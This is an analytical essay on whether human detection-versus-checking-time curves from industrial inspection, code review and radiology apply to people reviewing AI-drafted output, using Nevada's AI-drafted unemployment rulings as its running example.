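# Do human inspection-rate curves apply to checking AI-generated output?

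## What a detection-versus-rate curve says, and what transfer would mean

A detection-versus-rate curve shows how the probability that a checker finds an error that is present depends on how fast they check. Engineers and psychologists have measured such curves for manufactured goods, printed text and computer code. More and more of what people check comes from AI systems, and it is an open question whether the same curves apply to it.

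When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about their unemployment benefits, for example, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under a contract with Google, an AI tool is to read the transcript, compare it with state and federal law and draft the ruling, which the referee then checks and signs. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the unemployment agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the referee could spend "another three to five" minutes on the check. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a spokesperson estimated 10 to 30 minutes when the tool was still weeks from release. Both figures are officials' estimates, and nobody had timed referees checking drafts with known errors.

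Now suppose that each referee has a queue of AI drafts and a quota of twelve an hour. Employers do impose paces like this. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes *The Guardian*'s account of a worker who read, fact-checked and rated AI answers of about 500 words, and whose time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15.

A quota of twelve items an hour allows five minutes per item. If t is the time per item in minutes, the checking rate is 60/t items an hour, so plotting detection against time gives the same information as plotting it against rate. The curve over time is easier to write down.

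### Misses, false alarms and suspicion

The referee can pass a wrong ruling, which is a miss, or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. The number of possible misses depends on the error rate, q, which is the share of drafts that contain an error (psychologists call it prevalence). Nevada's contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. If the workers judged well, a tool that only just met this requirement would have a q of about 0.1.

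A miss rate alone doesn't show how good a checker is, since someone who flags every draft never misses anything. Psychologists therefore split performance into sensitivity, how well a checker tells wrong items from right ones, and criterion, how much suspicion they need before flagging one. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, a paper on reading skill, defines it as z(hits) − z(false alarms). Here a hit is a wrong draft that the checker flags, and z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations along a normal curve.

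Suppose one referee flags 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of sound ones, while a colleague flags 50% of wrong drafts and about 4.6% of sound ones. Both have a d′ of 1.68, so they are equally good at telling wrong drafts from sound ones. The colleague misses two and a half times as many errors because he needs more suspicion before objecting. Any comparison of checking speeds therefore has to include false alarms as well as hits, since a hurried checker can keep the hit rate up by flagging drafts on a hunch, without having found any errors in them.

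### The model and its parameters

Write p(t) for the detection probability, the chance that a checker finds an error present in an item within t minutes. The model is:

p(t) = A(1 − e^(−(t − t0)/κ)) for t above t0, and p(t) = 0 otherwise.

The start-up time, t0, is the number of minutes the checker needs to read and understand the material before they could find any error. Stanfield's case for a short check in effect assumes that t0 is small, because the referees sat through the hearing and so "they know what they're looking for." That is plausible for the facts of the hearing. But Stanfield also told Route Fifty that the tool can retrieve law a referee may never have seen, which the referee would have to learn before checking how the tool used it.

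The time constant, κ, is the mean time a checker takes to find a detectable error once effective checking has begun. The ceiling, A, is the share of errors the checker would find with unlimited time. If A is 0.6, this checker, using this method, would miss four errors in ten however long they looked.

*Two-component model of security inspection*, by Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, describes the X-ray screening of airport bags in nearly the same terms. It divides the screener's time into search time and non-search time. It attributes the rising part of the curve to limited resources and the flat top to limited data, because past a certain point the image contains nothing more that would help. Its non-search time includes decision time, so it is close to t0 but not identical.

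The exponential comes from assuming that each glimpse is an independent chance to find the error. *Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956), a founding paper of the mathematics of search, treated separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. If a glimpse takes three seconds and has a 1% chance of revealing the error, the chance of having found it after n glimpses is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% after five minutes, or 100 glimpses. The formula above is the continuous version of this calculation, with κ equal to three seconds divided by 0.01, or five minutes. Independence is a strong assumption because it means that a checker who has searched for an hour without success is no more likely to find the error in the next glimpse than one who has just started.

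With κ at five minutes throughout, the model gives these detection probabilities:

| Minutes per draft | Drafts per hour | A = 1, t0 = 0 | A = 0.6, t0 = 0 | A = 1, t0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 24 | 39% | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 12 | 63% | 38% | 45% |
| 10 | 6 | 86% | 52% | 80% |
| 20 | 3 | 98% | 59% | 97% |

A referee can approach perfect detection by taking more time if the ceiling is 1, but a ceiling of 0.6 limits detection to 60%. In that case, doubling the time per check from ten minutes to twenty raises detection only from 52% to 59%. A start-up time of two minutes matters most when checks are short. At 24 drafts an hour, the referee spends most of each check understanding the draft, and detection is 10% instead of the 39% it would be with no start-up time. At three drafts an hour, the two minutes make little difference.

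The effect of a faster pace also depends heavily on κ. Suppose a timer drops from 30 minutes to 15, as it did for the worker in Casilli's quotation, with A = 1 and t0 = 0. If κ is five minutes, detection falls from nearly 100% to 95%, so the employer halves the labour with few extra missed errors. If κ is fifteen minutes, detection falls from 86% to 63%.

Using the average detection time in an office's records as κ underestimates it. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), a paper on US Army search models, points out that κ refers to a search with no time limit, and that the mean time to detect is shorter under a limit. If κ is 5 minutes and the limit is five minutes, the errors a checker finds take about 2.1 minutes on average, because errors that would take longer than five minutes to find are never recorded. An office that used 2.1 minutes as κ would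 predict 91% detection at its present pace, when the true figure would be 63%.

### Three meanings of "the curve transfers"

At least two papers already apply the curve to AI output. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of offices where AI drafts wait for human attention, uses an exponential with a ceiling, so some errors survive any amount of review. (In its notation, κ is a rate, so larger means faster, and p is the chance that an error remains.) *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on what it means for AI to save time, uses the version without a ceiling or a start-up time, and works through an example with κ at five minutes. Both papers assume the curve for human checkers without measuring it. That is reasonable in a model, but it leaves unclear which of three claims they make by applying the curve to AI output.

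The weakest claim is about the direction of the effect, that faster checking finds less. It applies to one checker working on one kind of draft at different speeds. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) distinguishes cases where the worker's own resources are the limit, so speed and accuracy should trade off, from changes to the whole system, which can improve both at once. An office that buys better software, checks faster and finds more has therefore not refuted the claim, because it has moved to a different curve.

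A stronger claim is that detection climbs steeply at first and then levels off along an exponential. If so, someone who has measured detection at one or two speeds can predict it at another. This claim can fail even if detection does rise with time. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which concerns people looking for a target on a screen, places human search between two extremes, in which the searcher either keeps no memory of where they have looked or covers everything once. Suppose a referee goes through each draft exactly once, line by line, in ten minutes, and recognises any error on reaching it. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, p(t) rises in a straight line, reaching 25% at 2.5 minutes, 50% at five and 100% at ten. The mean time to find it is five minutes, just as in the exponential case with κ = 5, where the figures were 39%, 63% and 86%. De Guenin (1961),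 in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential fairly realistic in many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" to it in others, and worked out how to allocate effort without assuming it.

The strongest claim is that κ, t0 and A keep the same values, so any working rule based on them, such as a maximum number of lines of code per hour, also carries over. These values are the most useful thing to carry over and the easiest to get wrong, because they depend on the size of the item as well as the kind of error. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), which models journal peer review, makes a related distinction between the depth of a review and the reviewer time it takes, because a broader paper can take longer even when the reviewer examines it less deeply.

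A curve fitted to human-written work can predict the right direction for AI output and still get the numbers badly wrong. Suppose an office has learned that κ = 5 and A = 1 for rulings written by people, while the true values for AI drafts are κ = 15 and A = 0.6, with no start-up time in either case. At 24, 12 and 6 drafts an hour, its referees found 39%, 63% and 86% of errors in the human-written rulings, but they find only 9%, 17% and 29% in the AI drafts. Faster checking still finds less, and the curve is still an exponential with a ceiling. But at the office's quota of 12 an hour, detection has fallen from 63% to 17%, and no slower pace would bring it back to 63%, because the ceiling is now 60%.

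### The argument for transfer

Applying an old curve to AI output with its numbers unchanged, and knowing that this is correct, requires five premises.

1. Detection depends on the time spent. To test this, give people the same faulty drafts at assigned speeds. If they find as much at twenty an hour as at two, the premise is false for that kind of error. This could happen because the ceiling is close to zero. A referee who reads a ruling that rests on the wrong statute, and never opens the statute, may gain nothing from a second reading or a third.

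2. People find errors in AI output by the same process as older errors. A proofreader's eye travels down the page until it reaches a misspelling, which looks wrong where it stands. In trials on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent, Nevada's tool at times cited an incorrect state law and at times failed to gather information from all the documents (the agency's director said that both faults had been fixed). An omitted document is nowhere on the page. The referee can discover it only by going back to the file, and the curve for such an error might lie flat for eight minutes and then jump at the moment the file comes out. A jump like that would count against the premise, as would a lower ceiling for AI errors than for human errors of the same seriousness.

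3. How often errors occur does not change the chance of finding one. The formula for p(t) has no q in it. Yet a referee who works at twelve an hour meets a wrong draft about every fifty minutes if q is 10%, and about once in eight hours if the tool improves to 1%. An experimenter could hold the faulty draft and the time limit fixed and change only the number of sound drafts around it. If the share of errors found then falls, q belongs in the formula, and a curve measured where errors were common will overstate detection where they are rare.

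4. Checkers look as hard as before. A quota sets the minutes on the clock, and the model needs minutes of effective checking. If a referee with five minutes spends half of them on the draft and half on the next case's paperwork, detection falls from 63% to 39% with no change in the official pace. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, described one route to this: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Lijo makes the dependence formal, with a worker who sets the checking time by the error rate they believe in, so that too much faith in the tool shortens the check. The premise fails if people open fewer files, or stop sooner, on a draft with an AI label than on the identical draft with a human name on it.

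5. Somebody can count the misses. Detection is the number of errors found divided by the number present, and the second figure needs ground truth, an independent record of which items are in fact wrong. One source of it is seeded errors, which an experimenter puts in on purpose. The count fails if seeded errors are easier to find than natural ones, or if competent judges with ample time cannot agree on which drafts are wrong. Nevada's 90% standard depends on this premise, because state workers do the judging. If they caught 63% of the tool's errors and raised no false alarms, a tool that was wrong in nearly 16 cases out of 100 would still pass.

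Counting catches is no substitute for measuring the detection rate, because the count can rise while the rate falls. With q at 10%, κ at five minutes, A = 1 and no start-up time, a referee who works for ten hours at six drafts an hour finds about five errors and misses about one. At 24 drafts an hour, the referee finds about nine errors in the same ten hours and misses between fourteen and fifteen. A supervisor who saw only the catches would conclude that the faster quota had nearly doubled the value of the check.

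The three meanings of transfer depend on different premises. If detection depends on time, faster checking finds less, even if AI errors are rarer and harder to see than earlier errors. The exponential shape carries over only if the search process is also the same as before. For the old numbers to carry over, both premises must hold, the chance of detecting an error must not depend on how common errors are, and checkers must try as hard as before. Being able to count misses is a separate premise, because the curve could hold exactly without it. But an office that couldn't count misses would have no grounds for choosing twelve an hour over six or twenty-four.

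## What was measured on manufactured goods, text and code

Testing the first premise, that detection depends on the time spent, requires items with known errors and a pace set by the experimenter. Checkers who choose their own pace may slow down for reasons that also affect how many errors they find. Several researchers on industrial inspection met both conditions, but most researchers on code review, whose speed limits programmers still quote, did not.

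### Inspection at a set pace

Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) is the best historical support for applying a curve from one kind of work to another. It describes seven studies that found similar results across product types. Even for manufactured goods, though, the paper's theoretical models only partly explained these results. Similar results are also weak evidence for a common time constant, since two curves can have the same shape when one product needs two seconds of inspection and the other needs two minutes.

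Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, used a computer to set the pace. Each display showed a cross made of the letter I inside a frame of plus signs, with 100 zeros scattered around it as clutter. In a faulty display the cross stood one position off centre, or had an arm one letter too long, or contained a T in place of an I. Six psychology students saw each display for half a second or one second and then answered whether it had a flaw. Six others took as long as they liked, with instructions that stressed speed for some sets and accuracy for others. About half the displays were faulty. The students gave these percentages of correct answers, with the average response time in brackets where they chose their own pace:

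| Flaws to look for | Half a second | One second | Own pace, speed stressed | Own pace, accuracy stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 88% | 95% | 96% (0.76 s) | 96% (0.93 s) |
| Three types | 83% | 86% | 90% (1.04 s) | 94% (1.68 s) |

Averaged over both rows, the extra half second raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, and a gap that large would arise less than 3% of the time if viewing time made no difference. The effect on detection was probably larger than five percentage points, because students could get about 50% right by guessing. Schlegel and Beneke's software recorded misses and false alarms separately, but the paper gives only the totals. If the students raised no false alarms, they found 70% of the flaws at 85% accuracy and 80% at 90% accuracy.

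The same assumption allows a rough check on the exponential. Students looking for three types of flaw found 66% in half a second. With no ceiling and no start-up time, they should have found 66% of the remaining flaws in another half second, for a total of 88%, but they found only 72%. A ceiling near 73% would explain the shortfall, but the self-paced students found 80% in an average of 1.04 seconds. With six students in each group, any of these gaps could be noise. The experiment shows that more time helped, but it tested too few viewing times to show the curve's shape.

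Schlegel and Beneke also describe earlier experiments on who controls the pace. McFarling and Heimstra had people inspect 255 slides of printed circuits. Half of the inspectors followed a machine's pace for 52 minutes, about 12 seconds a slide, and half worked at their own pace but were asked to finish in the same time. The self-paced inspectors found more defects, but they might have taken longer. Eskew and Riche (1982) therefore paired each self-paced inspector with a machine-paced one. The self-paced inspector decided when to move on, and both saw the same items for the same time. The self-paced inspector still did better.

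One plausible reason is that an inspector who controls the pace can spend longer on an item that puzzles him, while his partner gets the extra seconds whether or not he needs them. If so, knowing that a referee averages five minutes a draft would not be enough to predict his detection rate. A referee who can spend two minutes on a simple ruling and eight on a difficult one should do better than one whose screen moves on every five minutes.

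Measuring a whole curve with fixed time limits is laborious, because each limit needs its own batch of items. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, compared this method with a less laborious one, search to completion, in which people look until they find the target. The share of searches that end within t seconds then estimates p(t) for every t at once. Twelve practised subjects did a computer-generated search task, and only one of fifteen comparisons between the methods gave a significant difference. If the methods were identical, fifteen independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still give at least one such difference 54% of the time. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that search to completion can measure a curve with less work.

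A curve built from search times alone leaves out the decision to stop searching, which matters for checking AI drafts. People who search to completion know there is something to find, whereas a referee has to decide when to give up on a draft that may contain no error.

### Planted errors in a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet is more like a written ruling than a cross of I's is, because a wrong formula can look much like a right one. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

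Panko discouraged haste and did not compare speeds, so 63% is a single point on a curve, and the experiment cannot test the first premise directly. It does give some information about the ceiling. The groups found no new errors when they met and only pooled what their three members had already found. One group lost an error that a member had found alone. If all errors had been equally easy to find, and each student had independently had a 63% chance of finding each one, three students together would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The single lost error can't explain the gap between 95% and the groups' 83%, because it was one of 160 (twenty groups with eight errors each).

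The likelier explanation is that some errors were much harder to find than others, and Panko found that certain types were especially difficult to detect. For example, if 16% of the errors were invisible to everyone and each student had a 75% chance of finding any of the rest, an individual would find 63% on average and a group of three would find 83%, which matches both results. The real errors surely weren't divided so neatly. But when some errors are much harder than others, the curve rises quickly while people find the easy ones and then nearly flattens, so someone who had measured only the early part would expect too much from extra time.

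The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone, so a checker's feeling of having looked long enough is a poor basis for setting the time per item.

### The speed limits from Cisco

Software teams have had numerical limits on review speed for decades. The most widely repeated ones come from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells a code review tool called Code Collaborator. According to SmartBear's account on CMCrossroads, a site for software developers, 50 developers used the tool for ten months to review every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code, an average of 1,280 lines per review. The tool logged the lines reviewed, the hours spent and the defects found.

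SmartBear advised reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It believed that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The average review was more than three times as long as SmartBear's recommended maximum of 400 lines.

The advice is based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines, which fell as reviewers went faster. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009), a blogger's reading of the full study, reports that reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews in the sample and that the average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines. Reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour had above-average defect density, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average density.

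The two accounts describe the sample differently. According to Conley, SmartBear picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and read the discussions because the defect counts in the tool's database were unreliable. The CMCrossroads account describes a random sample of 300 reviews that all had notes from the code's author, used for a different purpose. Only about 15% of the reviews, or some 375, had such notes, so this sample would have included most of those and could not represent all 2,500.

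The definition of a defect was also broad. In Conley's reading, it covered any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including tidier names and clearer comments. In a 1997 experiment at Lucent Technologies by Porter, Siy and colleagues (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*), 60% of the issues that reviewers raised led only to changes in readability or style, 18% were true defects, and 22% required no change. If Cisco's changes had the same ratio of true defects to style changes, only about seven of its 32 defects per 1,000 lines were true ones.

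### Why defect density is not detection

SmartBear justified defect density as a measure of effectiveness with the example of two reviewers who look at the same code. If one finds more defects, that reviewer was more effective. This is sound because both reviewers had the same number of defects to find. SmartBear then extended the measure to reviews of different code by dividing the number of defects found by the number of lines, which works only if all code has the same number of defects per line.

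The defect density a reviewer finds is the density present multiplied by the share the reviewer detects. As a rule of thumb, CMCrossroads gives at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines for new code and perhaps 20 to 30 for mature code. A reviewer who finds every defect in mature code with 25 per 1,000 lines will report 25. A reviewer who misses 40% of the defects in new code with 50 per 1,000 lines will report 30 and appear to be the better reviewer.

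Faulty code takes longer to review because a reviewer who finds a defect has to stop, understand it and write it up. Differences between pieces of code therefore affect review speed and do more than add noise. Suppose reviewers find exactly 60% of defects however fast they go. Each piece of code has 300 lines and takes 30 minutes to read if clean, and each defect found adds five minutes.

| Defects present | Defects found | Minutes spent | Lines an hour | Found per 1,000 lines |
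|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 600 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 45 | 400 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 300 | 20 |
| 20 | 12 | 90 | 200 | 40 |

A manager who plotted density against speed would see it fall from 40 at 200 lines an hour to zero at 600, and might well impose a limit of 200. The limit wouldn't improve detection, because these reviewers detect 60% of defects at every speed. Let r be the reading speed on clean code, c the hours each defect found adds, R the measured speed and d the defects found per line. The time per line is 1/R = 1/r + cd, so d = (1/R − 1/r)/c. Therefore d falls as R rises, and the formula doesn't include the detection probability.

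Cisco's own figures are open to the same suspicion. SmartBear told teams to expect about 15 defects an hour, and Conley quotes its conclusion that the hourly rate was constant whatever the external factors. Defect density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour. At a constant 15 defects an hour, it would be 75 per 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, 37.5 at 400 and 15 at 1,000. It would fall below the average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour, close to the 450 that SmartBear reported as the point where most reviews fall below average. The match may be partly coincidence, since 15 is a rough figure. Still, this arithmetic would produce a limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour even if nobody's detection had changed.

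A real loss of detection would fit the constant hourly rate equally well. If all the code had 75 defects per 1,000 lines, reviewers who found 15 an hour would catch all of them at 200 lines an hour and a fifth of them at 1,000. The density figures cannot distinguish this case from one in which reviewers slow down on bad code. Conley's post reports that different reviewers sometimes took very different times over the same piece of code, which counts against slowing down as the whole explanation. Comparing what the faster and slower reviewers found in that code would have held the number of defects fixed.

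Padding can also make a review look fast and poor. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on 100 difficult lines and finds four defects, which gives 200 lines an hour and 40 defects per 1,000 lines. If the same change also includes 400 lines in which a tool has renamed a variable, and the reviewer skips them, the figures become 1,000 lines an hour and eight defects per 1,000 lines, even though the reviewer did the same work on the difficult code.

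A low defect density is equally consistent with excellent code and with useless review. SmartBear faced this ambiguity when reviewers found hardly any defects in code that the author had annotated beforehand. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less careful, so that they checked only what the author pointed to. SmartBear read through the reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers had argued with the notes and raised points about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more believable from his own experience and wanted to know how often reviewers caught defects in the annotated lines. The two explanations call for opposite advice. The same problem would arise with an AI draft that comes with its own explanation.

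Later advice omits the caveat. SmartBear advertises a white paper with the claim that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Atlassian's *Code review best practices*, from another maker of programming tools, attributes the drop to reviewers' ability to identify defects, which SmartBear did not measure.

### Random assignment at Lucent

Porter and colleagues worked with professional developers writing a compiler for a telephone switch. Over 18 months they randomly assigned 88 inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers, with one or two separate inspections of the same code. Team size did not significantly affect the density of defects found.

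This looks like evidence against the first premise, because more reviewers means more hours spent on the same code. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of finding a defect, two would find 75% of defects and four would find 94%. But the experiment could have missed a real effect. Porter and colleagues stopped running single inspections by one reviewer after seven trials because those inspections found the fewest defects, and only 13 inspections had teams of four. Reviewers on the same team often found completely different defects, which is a reason to expect a larger team to find more.

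Porter and colleagues called density an inaccurate substitute for the share of defects found. They considered estimating the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but the reviewers found too few of the same defects. Tracking the code through testing and use would have been more accurate, but the results would have come too late for an experiment on a live project.

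In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) looked for the causes of the large differences between inspections. A model with the code's function, its length and the separate effects of two particular reviewers explained about half the variance in defects found. Team size still had no significant effect after they allowed for these factors. Choosing the right reviewer would have increased the number of defects found more than adding another reviewer.

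This follow-up also contains the most direct evidence on time. In 233 reports from individual reviewers, the correlation between hours of preparation and defects found was 0.26, so differences in time accounted for only about 7% of the variance. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because it could be a consequence of finding defects as well as a cause. They pointed out that this undermines advice to make reviewers spend a minimum amount of time. The correlation could also understate the effect of time, because reviewers at Lucent generally kept to at most 300 lines in at most two hours, and few of them worked at speeds where detection might fall sharply.

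### Code reviews with a denominator

A few studies of code have a usable total of defects against which to measure review. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time and every defect at each step. Defects found in testing are ones the earlier review missed, so the log gives the share of defects that the review removed.

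Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Speed remained a significant factor after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for programmer ability and other features of the process. These results are much better evidence than Cisco's because they measure the share of defects found, which doesn't rise just because the code contains more defects. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from Personal Software Process courses, reports that design reviews catch 53% of design defects.

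But the programmers still chose their own speeds. One who reviewed slowly may also have been having a more careful day, or working on a program whose defects were easier to see, and statistical controls may not remove such differences. The programmers were also reviewing their own work. They already knew what the code should do, so their start-up time was probably short, but they were likely to repeat any misunderstanding that had caused a defect. Someone reviewing AI output didn't write it, so they probably need longer to start but are less likely to repeat the misunderstanding. The limit of 200 lines an hour may therefore be too high or too low for them.

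Defects found later are also an incomplete count of what a review missed. If a program has 100 defects, a slow review finds 50, and testing finds 60% of the rest, the log contains 80 defects. The review then appears to have caught 63% when it caught 50%. If a fast review finds 20 of the 100 and testing finds 48 more, the review appears to have caught 29% when it caught 20%. The measured rates rank the two reviews correctly, but both are too high. The error grows as testing gets weaker, and with no later testing every review would score 100%.

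*When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, McCann's study of team inspections at Lockheed Martin, uses the same kind of denominator, defining effectiveness as the share of all eventually discovered defects that the inspection found. McCann fitted a straight line in which effectiveness is 1 − 0.00075R, where R is the number of lines a reviewer prepares per hour of labour. Every extra 100 lines an hour therefore lowers effectiveness by 7.5 percentage points.

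The original project data were proprietary, and McCann's published figures are simulated to have the same characteristics, so readers cannot check the fit against the real inspections. McCann's test for the slope uses the threshold for seven degrees of freedom, which implies a line fitted to eight or nine data points. The slope is about nineteen times its standard error, so these figures show a clear downward trend. But with so few points, a curved relationship can look straight over the range where a team normally works.

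### A straight line or an exponential

McCann's line reaches zero at about 1,330 lines an hour and gives negative detection beyond that. McCann notes that a non-linear model would work better for speeds near either end. The exponential with no start-up time never reaches zero, because even a glance has some chance of finding an error. The table compares McCann's line with an exponential where A = 1, t0 = 0 and κ is set to 9.5 seconds a line so that the two agree at 200 lines an hour.

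| Lines an hour | Seconds a line | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 93% | 98% |
| 200 | 18 | 85% | 85% |
| 400 | 9 | 70% | 61% |
| 800 | 4.5 | 40% | 38% |
| 1,200 | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 0% | 17% |

Between 100 and 800 lines an hour, the two forms differ by at most about ten points, which is too little to distinguish them with data as scattered as Lucent's. They differ more at speeds that careful teams avoid. To learn whether a three-second check is poor or nearly worthless, which makes a large difference to its cost, an office would have to measure detection at that speed.

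McCann's formula is linear in review speed but not in time per line. With s seconds spent on each line of code, it becomes 1 − 2.7/s, so detection is zero up to 2.7 seconds a line, reaches 50% at 5.4 seconds and then flattens out. The 2.7 seconds act like a start-up time, and an exponential with the same start-up time would also reach zero at 1,330 lines an hour. The substantive difference between the two forms in the table is therefore whether a reviewer must spend some minimum time reading before detecting anything. Such a minimum seems likely for code and rulings. Conley quotes SmartBear's advice to spend at least five minutes on a review even if only one line has changed, which makes sense only if there is such a minimum.

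Researchers on visual inspection didn't settle on a single form either. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) covers items with several types of fault and assumes random search, which gives the exponential. A companion paper by the same team, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, derives similar models for inspectors who cover the item in order. Both papers treat how the inspector searches as something to establish before choosing a speed, and an office would need to establish this for its referees too.

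### How the tasks compare

The first premise is well supported for visible flaws, in experiments where the researchers set the inspection time and knew what the flaws were. Kemerer and Paulk's results make it likely for code, but Cisco's density curve adds little evidence. None of these studies gives numbers that an office could safely apply to checking AI drafts, because the tasks differ in how visible errors are, how common they are and how missed errors are identified. Reading medical scans and examining patents are closer to checking AI drafts in how visible errors are, since errors there can also look right.

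| Task | Visibility of an error | Error rate | Ground truth | Did researchers set the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated factory inspection (Schlegel and Beneke) | Visible on the display | About half of the displays | Complete, because software drew the flaws | Yes |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | Some types much harder to see than others | Eight in one spreadsheet | Complete for the seeded errors | No |
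| Programmers' own work (Kemerer and Paulk) | Often depends on knowing what the program should do | Varies by program | Partial, from defects that turned up later | No |
| Team inspection at Lockheed Martin (McCann) | As above | 40 per 1,000 lines in McCann's example | Partial, from defects that turned up later | No |
| Team inspection at Lucent (Porter and colleagues) | As above | Unknown | None for defects that reviewers missed | No, only team size and number of inspections |
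| Review of changes at Cisco (CMCrossroads) | As above | Unknown; reviewers found 32 per 1,000 lines | None for defects that reviewers missed | No |
| AI-drafted benefit rulings in Nevada | May show only in the statute or the case file | About one in ten, if the tool only just met its contract | State workers' own judgement | No |

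## Errors that look right

Anyone who looked at the right spot on the screen could see the flaws in Schlegel and Beneke's displays, but an AI draft can contain errors that nobody would notice by looking at it. The second premise is that people find such errors by the same process as older ones. Whether that is true depends on what a checker has to do to find them.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose an AI tool ends a draft ruling on an unemployment appeal with this paragraph (an invented case under invented regulations):

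> The claimant resigned on 3 March, after the employer cut her week from 38 hours to 20. The employer's witness testifed that the cut was temporary. Under section 14 of the benefit regulations, a worker who leaves because of a substantial cut in hours has good cause. Since the employer dismissed the claimant, she can draw benefits from 10 March.

The misspelling "testifed" is a visible error. The ruling also contradicts itself, saying in the first sentence that the claimant resigned and in the last that the employer dismissed her. It cites section 14 for the rule about hours, but that section deals with overpayments and the rule is in section 41. This is a lookup error, since the referee has to open the regulations to find it. The ruling also omits the warning it should have given the employer about the 15-day limit for appeals, and nothing in the text shows that the warning is missing.

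Readers need almost no start-up time (κ) to find a visible error, because one pass over the text brings every word into view. For the same reason, an attentive reader's detection ceiling is close to 1.

The referee has to hold two sentences in mind to find the contradiction, so the start-up time lasts at least until the referee reaches the later one. κ also grows quickly with length, because four sentences make 6 pairs that could conflict and forty make 780, although a good reader compares only sentences about the same thing. The ceiling depends on how well the referee understands the subject. A referee who doesn't know that resignation and dismissal call for different legal tests may miss the conflict.

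A referee who only reads the draft can't detect the wrong section number unless they know the regulations by heart, so the ceiling on detection is zero. Once they open the regulations, the ceiling is close to 1, and the start-up time includes finding the right page. Detection also depends on how many such claims the draft makes. If it makes ten, one of which is wrong, and each takes two minutes to look up, the referee can check a quarter of them in five minutes and all of them in twenty. The chance of detection then rises in a straight line instead of following an exponential curve.

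To notice an omission, the referee needs an idea of what a complete ruling contains, and forming that idea is part of the start-up time. If they can remember six of the ten things a ruling must include, the ceiling on the chance of detection is 0.6. A printed checklist would raise that ceiling to nearly 1 for a missing appeal deadline, but it would help much less with a letter in the case file that the draft ignores.

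The next table applies the model to 400 errors, 100 of each kind, and a referee who reads carefully but opens nothing. The parameter values are made up for illustration.

| Kind of error | t0 (minutes) | κ (minutes) | A | Found in 5 minutes | Found in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 50 | 88 |
| Lookup | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 13 | 42 |
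| All | | | | 162 | 230 |

Reading for four times as long raises detection from 40% to 57%, and unlimited reading would raise it only to 60%. Opening the regulations could expose up to 100 more errors, more than the referee finds in the extra fifteen minutes.

### Scans read at double speed

Disease can look much like healthy tissue on a scan, so a radiologist has to do more than notice a mark that stands out. Keen (2015), in *The tradeoff dilemma*, describes a pilot experiment on reading speed by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, which averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds a scan, and 12 of similar difficulty in half the time. Another experienced radiologist then reviewed their reports.

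The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. A gap at least that large would arise about 3% of the time if speed made no difference. Four of the five did worse at double speed. Five of the 16 misses at double speed were on the simplest scans, so Sokolovskaya and colleagues concluded that hurrying can make radiologists miss obvious disease as well as subtle disease.

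These results fit the exponential but are a weak test of it. If each case contained exactly one major finding, then under an exponential with no ceiling or start-up time, halving the time would raise the miss rate from 10% to 32% (the square root of 0.1). The observed rate was 27%. But the number of major findings per case is unknown, and two speeds are too few to show the shape of a curve.

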